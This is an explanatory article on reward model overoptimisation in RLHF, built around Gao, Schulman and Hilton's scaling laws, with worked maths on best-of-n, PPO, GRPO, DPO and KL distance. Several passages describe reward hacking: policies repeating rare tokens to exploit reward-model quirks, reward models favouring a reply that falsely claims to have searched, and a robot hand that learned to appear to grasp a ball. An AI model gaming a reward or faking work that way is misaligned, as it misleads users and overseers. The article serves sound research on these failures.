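# Overoptimising a single reward: the Gao et al. scaling results and what happens when honesty, helpfulness or rigour is the only target

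## Reward models and how far training moves a model

Reward overoptimisation is a failure that occurs when developers train a machine-learning system against an imperfect score. At first the score and the real quality of the output rise together, but past some point the score keeps rising while the quality falls. The problem is older than language models, but it matters a good deal for them because nobody has a formula for a good answer, so developers have to train against a substitute. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the substitute is a second neural network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, three researchers at OpenAI, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), measured the rise and fall and fitted simple formulas that relate the quality of a model's answers to the distance that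 training has moved the model.

### From comparisons to a score

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer and samples one from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy, and here the word means the language model being trained. Developers first train the model to predict what comes next in a large body of text, then train it on human-written examples of good answers. This second stage is called supervised fine-tuning, and the resulting model is usually the initial policy for reinforcement learning.

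Training on example answers has limits, because writing an ideal answer is slow and qualities like tone or politeness have no single correct text to copy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write the best one. So developers collect comparisons. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives a pair of replies to a request for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One reply names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". A labeller picks the first. The resulting data contain the prompt, the preferred reply and the rejected one, but not the reason for the preference or its strength.

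The usual way to get from such choices to a number is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. Adding ten to every score changes none of these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary and researchers fix it by convention. Gao and colleagues set the initial policy's average score to zero. Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". The basic version assumes that the same hidden scores govern everyone's choices, although labellers differ.

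A reward model is the network that supplies r. Developers typically take a language model, remove the final layer, which outputs word probabilities, and attach one that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all comparisons of

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

If the network scores the winner two points above the loser, the loss on that pair is 0.13. If it scores the winner two points below the loser, the loss is 2.13, and the correction is much larger.

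In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the method to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models that the team trained on some of the contractors' rankings predicted the other contractors' choices about 70% of the time. That is close to the rate of agreement among the contractors, which is itself not high.

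An average of this kind can hide a consistent bias. In earlier OpenAI work on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues (2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*) asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When an improvement made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, while the larger of two reward models scored it higher only 63% of the time. A bias towards longer summaries barely lowers a reward model's overall accuracy, but it matters more once another model is trained to maximise the reward.

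### Two ways to push the score up

The simplest method is best-of-n, which samples n answers to the prompt from the initial policy, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. The language model never changes, so all the optimisation pressure comes from the selection. A larger n increases that pressure but takes more compute, because the model has to generate n answers to produce one.

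In the InstructGPT project, each round of reinforcement learning began with a customer's prompt. The policy, which is the model being trained, generated an answer, and the reward model gave the whole answer a single score. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusted the policy to make answers that scored higher than expected more probable and those that scored lower less probable. The expected score comes from another network, the value function, which PPO also trains. PPO limits how much the policy can change in a single update, which keeps training stable.

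Many developers now use a cheaper relative. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without the value function. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

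Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to a maths problem and an automatic checker gives 1 to the two correct ones and 0 to the other six. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal. GRPO saves memory by doing without PPO's value function, which is often as large as the policy itself. However, its estimate is noisier, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the group size, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). GRPO is still used with a right-or-wrong checker, for example in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample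 Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).

### KL distance

Either method moves the distribution of answers away from where it started. The standard measure of how far is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the initial policy gives to answer y, and π(y) for the probability after training or selection. Then

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where the sum runs over all possible answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Strictly it is not a distance, since swapping the two policies changes the result, but researchers commonly speak of KL distance anyway.

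Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work through the smallest possible case: a policy with two answers, each with probability ½, one of which has the higher reward. Under best-of-2 the worse answer survives only if both draws produce it, which happens a quarter of the time. The better answer therefore goes from ½ to ¾, and

KL = ¾ log(¾ ÷ ½) + ¼ log(¼ ÷ ½) = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131 nats

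As the number of draws grows, the probability of the better answer approaches 1 and the KL distance approaches its upper limit of log 2, or 0.693 nats. More generally, a policy that goes from giving an answer one time in N to giving it every time has moved log N nats. If it used to give the answer once in a thousand tries, it has moved 6.9 nats.

Nobody can carry out that sum for answers a paragraph long. For reinforcement learning, researchers estimate it by sampling from the trained policy and averaging the log ratio. For best-of-n there is a formula:

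KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula can be derived from ranks. Let u be the fraction of the initial policy's answers that score below a given answer. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1. The highest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. The log ratio of the two densities is log n + (n − 1) log u, and the average of log u under the second density is −1/n. The average log ratio is therefore log n − (n − 1)/n.

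| n | KL distance (nats) | Square root of KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 |

After the first few nats, each further nat of distance takes about 2.7 times as many sampled answers. Increasing the number of answers sixtyfold, from 1,000 to 60,000, adds only four nats.

The derivation assumes that no two draws tie. Several earlier papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is an upper bound. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives the same bound by another route. For the two-answer policy with n = 10, the formula gives 1.40 nats, but the true figure is 0.69. The error is small when the n samples seldom repeat an answer, which is a safe assumption for long free-form text but not for yes-or-no questions.

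Gao and colleagues state their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL distance, because KL behaves like a squared distance. If the two-answer policy's probability of giving one answer shifts from ½ to ½ + ε, where ε is small, the KL distance is about 2ε², so doubling the shift quadruples the KL and doubles d.

KL is a good enough measure of how much optimisation a policy has undergone within one method, but not across methods. Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-n and PPO policies with the same average reward and found that labellers judged them about equally good, although PPO had moved further from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward. A small change in the right place can also alter a policy's behaviour a great deal.

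Developers also use KL to limit how far training moves a model. They maximise the average reward minus β times the KL distance, where β is a number they choose. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to π₀(y)·e^(r(y)/β). For the two-answer policy with rewards of 1 and 0, the better answer's probability is 73% when β = 1 and above 99.99% when β = 0.1. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those on which the reward model was trained.

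### When the score and the goal part ways

The proxy reward is the score that training or selection maximises. It stands in for the real goal, usually people's considered judgement, which is expensive to collect in the quantities a careful measurement needs. Experimenters therefore often choose another score, called the gold reward, and treat it as the truth. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model to provide the gold reward and smaller ones as proxies, and no person judged the optimised answers.

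Overoptimisation means optimising the proxy past the point where the true, or gold, reward stops rising and starts to fall. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen this with human judges. They trained a series of summarisation policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked labellers to compare the output with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more optimisation, labellers' preference for them fell below the reward model's predictions. Eventually the two became anti-correlated, so summaries with higher scores tended to be worse.

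Reward hacking is a related term for behaviour that scores well by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions policies that repeat rare tokens (the words or word fragments a model builds text from) because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. Overoptimisation describes a curve, and one can occur without the other. For example, a policy may exploit a minor flaw while its answers are still improving on balance.

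Researchers usually describe all this as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote, in discussing British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later paraphrase, which Lambert traces to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. The law doesn't specify when the collapse comes or how bad it is. Later writers have divided it into four mechanisms.

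Overoptimisation also differs from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so it scores well on those and badly on new ones by the same measure. Testing on data held back from training therefore reveals overfitting. It doesn't reveal overoptimisation if the proxy is still the measure, because the policy has become better at raising the proxy and can earn high rewards on prompts it has never seen. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, therefore calls overoptimisation a problem of measurement rather than generalisation.

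The reward model, unlike the policy, does fail to generalise. Developers fit it to one distribution of answers, but optimisation then shifts the policy towards answers that were rare or absent in the comparison data. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee good results, because the model needs to be reliable on the answers that optimisation will favour. An accuracy of 70% on the initial policy's answers gives little information about that.

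The problems described so far come from errors in a score meant to measure overall quality. Many scores are meant to measure only part of it. A maths checker that returns 1 for a correct final answer makes few mistakes, but Liu and colleagues observe that such rewards "capture only a narrow notion of quality" and leave out helpfulness, safety, tone and style. Human labels can be narrow too. When criteria conflicted, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, then asked labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A reward that measured only helpfulness would be highest for the most helpful answer, even if that answer were false. A reward for only honesty or only rigour would likewise leave out the other qualities, even if it measured its own perfectly.

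## How Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured overoptimisation

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reported that human judges saw quality fall in one series of summarisation policies. This showed that overoptimisation happens, but one series was too little data to establish the shape of the curve or predict where it turns down. Gao and colleagues wanted a formula for the curve, and fitting one requires many measurements of answer quality at different distances from the initial policy. They got these measurements by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

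### Why they did not use human judges

Near its peak the curve is almost flat, so the differences in quality that matter are small and hard to detect with noisy human judgements. If people prefer one policy's answers to another's 52% of the time, the standard error of that figure with 2,500 comparisons is one percentage point, which is only just enough to distinguish the preference from an even split. Measuring ten points on each of ten curves that precisely would take 250,000 comparisons. The summarisation team's training set had about 65,000, which took labellers thousands of hours. Old labels are of little use for evaluating a new policy because it produces new answers.

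Bai and colleagues, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), faced the same expense at Anthropic and tried a cheaper check. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimised policies against one model and scored the answers with the other. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the second model gave lower scores than the first. Bai and colleagues note that both models may make the same mistakes, which this check would miss because they produce no gap between the scores.

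In Gao and colleagues' design, the second model's scores define what counts as good. This model labels the data used to train the proxy, then grades the answers produced by optimising against the proxy. Any disagreement between the two models is therefore the proxy's error by definition, and further measurements require only computer time.

### The set-up

The experiment reuses much of the InstructGPT project, including its human-written demonstrations and one of its reward models. The prompts are instructions for a wide range of language tasks. Gao and colleagues made the policies by fine-tuning pretrained models from the GPT-3 series on two passes through the demonstrations. The main policy has 1.2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network.

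The gold reward model has 6 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues had trained it on their contractors' rankings. They chose that size partly to save compute and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. The proxies have the same GPT-3 architecture but are smaller, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues also trained two even smaller proxies, but left them out because they did little better than chance.

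To make training data for the proxies, the team had the policy generate two answers to the same prompt. The gold model scored both, and the answer with the higher score counted as the preferred one. The team collected 100,000 synthetic comparisons this way, kept back 10% to measure how well each proxy predicted unseen pairs, and trained on the other 90,000. They then optimised against each proxy, by best-of-n or PPO, and used the gold model only to score the results. The PPO runs used mostly default settings and, apart from one comparison, no KL penalty.

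The labels contain no randomness, so a pair with gold scores of 0.51 and 0.50 gets the same kind of label as a pair with scores of 3 and 0. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random, but the results were noisier. Training on all-or-nothing labels leaves the proxy poorly calibrated, so after the experiments the team rescaled each proxy's scores to fit the gold model's probabilities on a validation set. They also scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1, so one unit of gold reward is one standard deviation. The rescaling makes proxy and gold rewards comparable, so the gap between them measures how far the policy has exploited the proxy.

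Measuring best-of-n at large n looks wasteful, since a single result for n = 1,000 uses up 1,000 answers. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 post by Hilton and Gao, describes a way round this. Draw N answers once and rank them by proxy score, from 1 for the worst to N for the best. In a random subset of n answers, the answer with rank k is the winner if the subset includes it and the other n − 1 members all rank below it. The probability of that is

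C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With four answers and n = 2, the probabilities from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives the expected gold score under best-of-n. The same N answers serve for every n up to N, so one large batch per prompt yields the whole curve.

Best-of-n experiments still require a lot of computing. Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the design with openly available models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) and stopped at n = 12,500. Generating and scoring that many answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors. Gao and colleagues went as far as n = 60,000. The OpenAI post helps explain that choice. In tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning had typically reached about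 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and best-of-n needs roughly 60,000 answers to reach 10 nats.

### The two formulas

Write R for the gold reward, which starts at zero, and d for the square root of the KL distance. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted their measurements:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β come from fitting the data separately for each method. In both formulas, α sets the gain and β sets a loss that grows with distance. The formulas differ in how R/d, the average gain per unit of distance, falls as d grows. Under best-of-n, it starts at α and drops by β for each unit of d. Under reinforcement learning, it equals α when d = 1 and drops by 0.69β every time d doubles. When R/d reaches zero, the answers are, on average, no better than those of the initial policy, and beyond that they are worse.

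A straight line in d is a reasonable starting point. Bai and colleagues had found that reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of KL during training. For a small change in the policy, KL grows with the square of the change, while reward grows in proportion to the change itself. This is because nobody has yet optimised the initial policy for this reward, so there is no reason to expect it to be at a maximum. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh later proved that a straight line in d is also an upper limit on the gain when very high scores are rare enough under the initial policy. If the scores have a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy at distance d can raise the average by more than 1.41σd, whatever the algorithm. The β term describes how far the gold reward falls away from a line.

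The peaks follow from setting the slope to zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which gives

d* = α / 2β, with a gold reward of α² / 4β

The curve is a parabola, so the gold reward is back at zero at twice the peak's d, or four times its KL distance. (In one caption Gao and colleagues label α/2β as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, which gives

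d* = e^(α/β − 1), with a gold reward of βd*

Here the gold reward returns to zero at 2.7 times the d at which it peaks, or 7.4 times the KL distance at the peak, so it falls over a longer distance than it rises.

Take best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2. These values are only an illustration and do not come from the experiment.

| d | KL distance (nats) | Answers per prompt (n) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
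| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | 196 billion | 0 |

Increasing the number of answers per prompt from 147 to 1,400 raises the gold reward by 0.05, and increasing it further to 22,000 cancels that gain. Even at n = 60,000 the gold reward is still 1.16, only 7% below its peak. The total loss at d = 5 would take an impractical 196 billion answers to every prompt. With numbers like these, best-of-n wastes a good deal of compute before it lowers the gold reward much.

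Nothing similar slows reinforcement learning. Each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced, and Gao and colleagues saw the KL distance grow roughly with the square of the number of steps when they applied no penalty. With α = 1 and β = 0.4 in the second formula, again as an illustration, the gold reward peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.5, or 20 nats, and is back at zero at 148 nats. Because α/β sits in an exponent, small errors in the constants can move the peak considerably. If β were 0.36, the peak would be at 35 nats. A developer using the formula to decide when to stop training would need a precise estimate of β.

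The constants for the two methods are not comparable. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n peak would be at 6.25 nats and the reinforcement-learning peak near 3,000. In the experiment, reinforcement learning did use much more KL than best-of-n, both before and after the peak. The methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward rather than distance. Reinforcement learning at first gets less gold reward for the same proxy reward, but it later reaches a higher peak.

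### How well the formulas held up

Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different expressions on their data and keeping the ones that worked best, not by deriving them from theory. Many expressions with two adjustable constants can fit a curve that rises and then bends, so a good fit alone is weak evidence.

The best-of-n formula passed a harder test. The team chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and report that the formula predicted the gold reward accurately. The extension is smaller than the sample counts suggest, since d rises only from 2.4 to 3.2, but it can still be informative. With the illustrative constants in the table, data up to n = 1,000 end just before the peak, so a forecast based on them has to predict a downturn that the data don't show. The test gives much less support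 for the formula at d = 4 or 5, where nobody can check it by drawing more samples.

The evidence for the reinforcement-learning formula is weaker. In the 2023 machine-learning conference version of the paper, Gao and colleagues explain that they chose this formula after seeing all the data. They then fitted α and β to the low-KL data alone and compared the resulting curve with the rest. This tests whether constants fitted early in training still hold later, but it doesn't test the choice of formula, because the later data had already influenced that choice.

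The formula also fails close to the starting point. As d approaches zero, −log d grows without limit, and so does the slope. Taken literally, the first tiny step of training would improve the answers at an infinite rate. This also conflicts with Mroueh's ceiling. If the gold scores have a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the example with α = 1 and β = 0.4 promises more than any policy can deliver at distances below about 0.13 nats. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula probably doesn't hold near the origin, and they tried two replacements with a finite slope there:

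- R = d(α − β log(1 + d)) starts with a slope of α, but its predictions at larger distances were substantially worse.
- R = d(α − βd^γ) also starts with a slope of α, but it needs a third constant, and the best fits gave small values of γ.

The small γ in the second replacement leads back to the original formula. One can rewrite α − βd^γ as

(α − β) − βγ × (d^γ − 1)/γ

and the last fraction approaches log d as γ shrinks. At d = 5, for instance, it is 1.75 when γ = 0.1 and 1.62 when γ = 0.01, while log 5 is 1.61. A power law with a small exponent is therefore almost the logarithmic formula with different constants, and the third constant buys little. The logarithm is best read as a convenient description of the middle and later parts of training.

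Gao and colleagues had less success modelling the proxy reward. The best-of-n proxy scores are almost a straight line when plotted against d, but they bend slightly and a straight-line fit worked badly. When the team applied the gold formulas to the proxy scores, the predictions were too low at larger distances for both methods, and they left the problem open. This matters in practice because the proxy reward is the only score a developer gets during training without extra measurement, and neither formula converts it into a gold score. To estimate α and β for the gold reward, a developer has to measure the gold reward, which outside a synthetic experiment means paying people. The forecast from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000 is encouraging because it suggests that measurements taken under light optimisation can predict the effects of heavier optimisation.

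A smaller uncertainty is the distance plotted on the horizontal axis of the best-of-n plots. Gao and colleagues calculated it as log n − (n − 1)/n, which Beirami and colleagues showed is only an upper bound. If the initial policy gives the highest-scoring answer to a prompt once in 1,000 tries, best-of-60,000 will almost always return that answer. The true distance for that prompt is then close to log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, but the formula gives 10.0. Some prompts in the experiment invite answers of a word or two, so the policy is likely to give the same answer repeatedly.

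### One riddle at increasing n

One of those prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n selected with the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a 12-million-parameter proxy, along with both scores.

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
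| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something with holes, for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that lets water in and damages vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-n selected the correct answer, a sponge, at n = 10, but later replaced it with a tornado. The proxy scored the sponge at 0.23 and the tornado at 0.90, so best-of-n had to select the tornado once it was in the sample. The gold score then fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Up to that point, the riddle shows overoptimisation on a small scale, with a proxy score that never falls and a gold score that rises and then drops.

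The rest of the table is less tidy, as the gold score recovers for the bore hole question and is at its highest for the pothole question. Gao and colleagues caution that individual questions don't follow the clean trend seen in averages over many. The formulas describe those averages, so even at the best value of d, the answers to some prompts will already be past their best, while others will still be improving.

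In the last row, the gold model scored the pothole at 0.55 and the sponge at 0.48. The experiment treats the gold model's scores as the truth, so the pothole counts as the better answer to the riddle, though any human reader would prefer the sponge.

### Limits of the experiment

The gold model is itself a proxy and predicts labellers' choices imperfectly. The experiment treats its mistakes as correct, so a policy that learns to exploit them appears to improve. Bai and colleagues found a clear case of such a mistake in their own reward models. They wrote two replies to a question that called for a web search. In one, the assistant admitted that it didn't know the answer. In the other, it pretended to have searched and gave a fluent account with small errors. The reward models scored the second reply much higher. If a gold model shared that weakness, an experiment of this design would count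 a shift towards such replies as an improvement.

For this reason the measured decline is probably too small. Gao and colleagues write that the synthetic method can give only a lower bound on overoptimisation, and that the underestimate is likely to get worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Their largest proxy has the same architecture as the gold model and half as many parameters, so the two may well share flaws. The labels are also cleaner than real ones, because the gold model, unlike a group of labellers, always labels the same pair the same way. To bring the design closer to practice, Coste and colleagues ran it both with clean labels and with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong.

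In an online discussion of the paper, Gao and colleagues separate three gaps between a reward model and what people want. The model becomes less reliable on answers unlike its training data, it doesn't capture even that data perfectly, and the data may not reflect what the labellers intended. The experiment covers only the first two. The third arises when labellers choose what merely looks right. In an earlier project, for example, a simulated robot hand learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. Gao and colleagues consider the omission of the third gap the main limitation of their study, and suggest that this gap "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty" of outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI system an objective that matches human intentions.

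*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) observes that nearly all earlier studies, like Gao et al., relied on synthetic gold rewards, because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to follow a training run. Its own more realistic test used the language model GPT-4o to imitate human judges. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a gold model with 32 billion parameters, trained on preferences inferred from votes on Reddit stories, and cautions that its results concern optimisation towards that model and not human judgement. The formulas and their constants depend on synthetic scores, but the rise and fall itself does not, since human judges' ratings of summaries had already shown it.

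The experiments also covered a narrow range of conditions, with only two policy sizes. All the reported experiments use InstructGPT-style prompts, although Gao and colleagues mention visually similar results with WebGPT, a system that answers questions by browsing the web. They consider their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately and warn that the formulas may not hold for systems that can.

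The gold model gives one number for overall preference. When that number falls, the answers may have become less accurate, less useful, longer or incoherent, and the score doesn't show which of these changes occurred. Reading the answers closely might have shown this, but in the online discussion Gao and colleagues say they did little analysis of that kind. Their proxies were imperfect copies of the gold model's broad score. They did not train a policy on a reward for honesty, helpfulness or rigour alone, or measure these qualities separately.

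## What shifts the peak, and how the result has held up

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model, the amount of data it was trained on, and the size of the policy. The first two made a large difference to the peak, but policy size made surprisingly little. Other researchers have since looked for the same rise and fall with other training methods and newer models, and most found it.

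### Larger reward models

Gao and colleagues isolated the effect of reward-model size by varying only the size of the proxy, keeping the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and the 90,000 training comparisons fixed. Both constants in the best-of-n formula changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on size, so they held it constant and described the whole effect through β. The trends were regular enough to predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size.

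With α fixed, a modest fall in β moves the reinforcement-learning peak a long way. If α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4, the value in the earlier illustration, moves the peak from 7 to 20 nats and raises the gold reward there from 1.36 to 1.79. A better reward model has a lower β, so it lets a developer train for longer and get better answers, but the formula still has a peak.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports a similar benefit when the reward model is a language model that reads two stories and picks the better one. The experimenters trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against judges of different sizes and rated the results on the Elo scale used in chess, with the gold model deciding each match. Among judges that chose without writing out any reasoning, the peak rating rose from 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1,549 with 8 billion and 1,719 with 14 billion,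 so the gains continued even when the judge was larger than the policy.

There is also some human evidence on proxy quality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* tested best-of-n with up to 2,048 samples, using three of its reward models and ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference text. Selecting by ROUGE gave clearly worse summaries, and their quality fell much faster under heavy selection.

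### More comparisons

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. Below about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them barely raised the gold reward. Above that threshold, they all improved with more data, the larger ones generally faster. Larger models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, which contradicted other results inside OpenAI, so the team warns that this may be a quirk of the set-up.

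Training the reward models on new comparisons lowered their loss much more than repeating old ones, which barely helped. The team compared four passes over 2,000 comparisons with one pass over 8,000 to test whether a small dataset gives the model too few training updates. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Four passes brought it to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 brought it to 0.655.

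If size and data both help by making the reward model more accurate, two reward models with the same validation loss should withstand optimisation equally well, even if they differ in size and training data. Gao and colleagues proposed this and found weak evidence for it. Later results make it look doubtful, at least when reward models are compared by accuracy rather than validation loss. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and models of similar accuracy could produce policies that performed differently.

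*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports a case where training against a less accurate judge produced a better policy. The experimenters saved copies of one judge at several stages of its training and used each copy to train a policy. A copy that agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of test pairs produced a better policy than a later copy that agreed on 82.3%. The test pairs were stories by human writers, whereas during policy training the judge compared stories by the policy.

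### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, although the two looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward. KL is misleading in such comparisons because it counts every change in the distribution of answers, even those that don't affect the reward. Suppose an answer has 20 places where the initial policy is equally likely to use either of two synonyms, and training settles on one synonym in each place. Each choice adds log 2 to the KL, so the policy moves 13.9 nats without its answers getting better or worse, whereas best-of-60,000 moves only 10 nats. Conversely, if a policy is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" to some question, training it to answer "no" every time moves it only 0.69 nats, but that change could matter a great deal.

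Best-of-n changes the distribution only by selecting on the score, so little of its KL comes from changes that don't affect the score, such as swapped synonyms. Reinforcement learning can shift the distribution in many ways at once, so a developer who finds that best-of-n peaks at 6 nats still knows little about when to stop PPO.

### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. It starts from the ideal policy under a KL penalty, in which each answer's probability is proportional to π₀(y)·e^(r(y)/β). (This β is the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with the β in Gao and colleagues' formulas.) Solving for the reward gives

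r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + a constant

The constant is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when this expression replaces the scores in the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between two scores. The resulting loss contains only the policy's own probabilities, so developers can train the policy directly on people's comparisons.

Overoptimisation also occurs when a model is trained directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty strengths. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred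 a model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as the KL distance grew. Under weak penalties, most models peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a parabola in KL. But a parabola in d, the square root of KL, which they had used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the formula. The experiment supports a hump-shaped curve in d but gives little reason to prefer the logarithmic formula to the parabola in d.

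The cause must be somewhat different here, since no reward model scores new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a finite set of comparisons leaves the best policy undetermined. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, with two labellers disagreeing about which of the first two is better and nobody looking at the third. The DPO loss is then at its minimum whenever the first two answers are equally likely. A policy could meet that condition by giving each of them half the time, or by giving the third answer almost every time and splitting the remaining probability evenly between the first two.

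### Policy size

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, first against a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters and then against one with 3 billion. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although one might expect a larger policy to find a reward model's flaws sooner. The larger policy started with better answers, gained less from optimisation, and moved a shorter KL distance in the same number of training steps.

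Gao and colleagues cite a possible explanation from work that treats RLHF as Bayesian inference, with the initial policy as the prior. On this view, a larger model would provide a more accurate prior without optimising harder against the reward model.

Two policies, one five times the size of the other, are weak evidence for a general rule. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) lists the result alongside earlier findings that more capable agents often exploit a badly specified reward more, reaching a higher proxy reward and a lower true one.

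Later comparisons between policy sizes have given mixed results. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model did worst. Under the same settings, it moved much further in KL than the largest and began to deteriorate almost immediately. But in DPO one network serves as both policy and reward model, so the larger model's advantage may come from being a better reward model, which would fit Gao and colleagues' other results.

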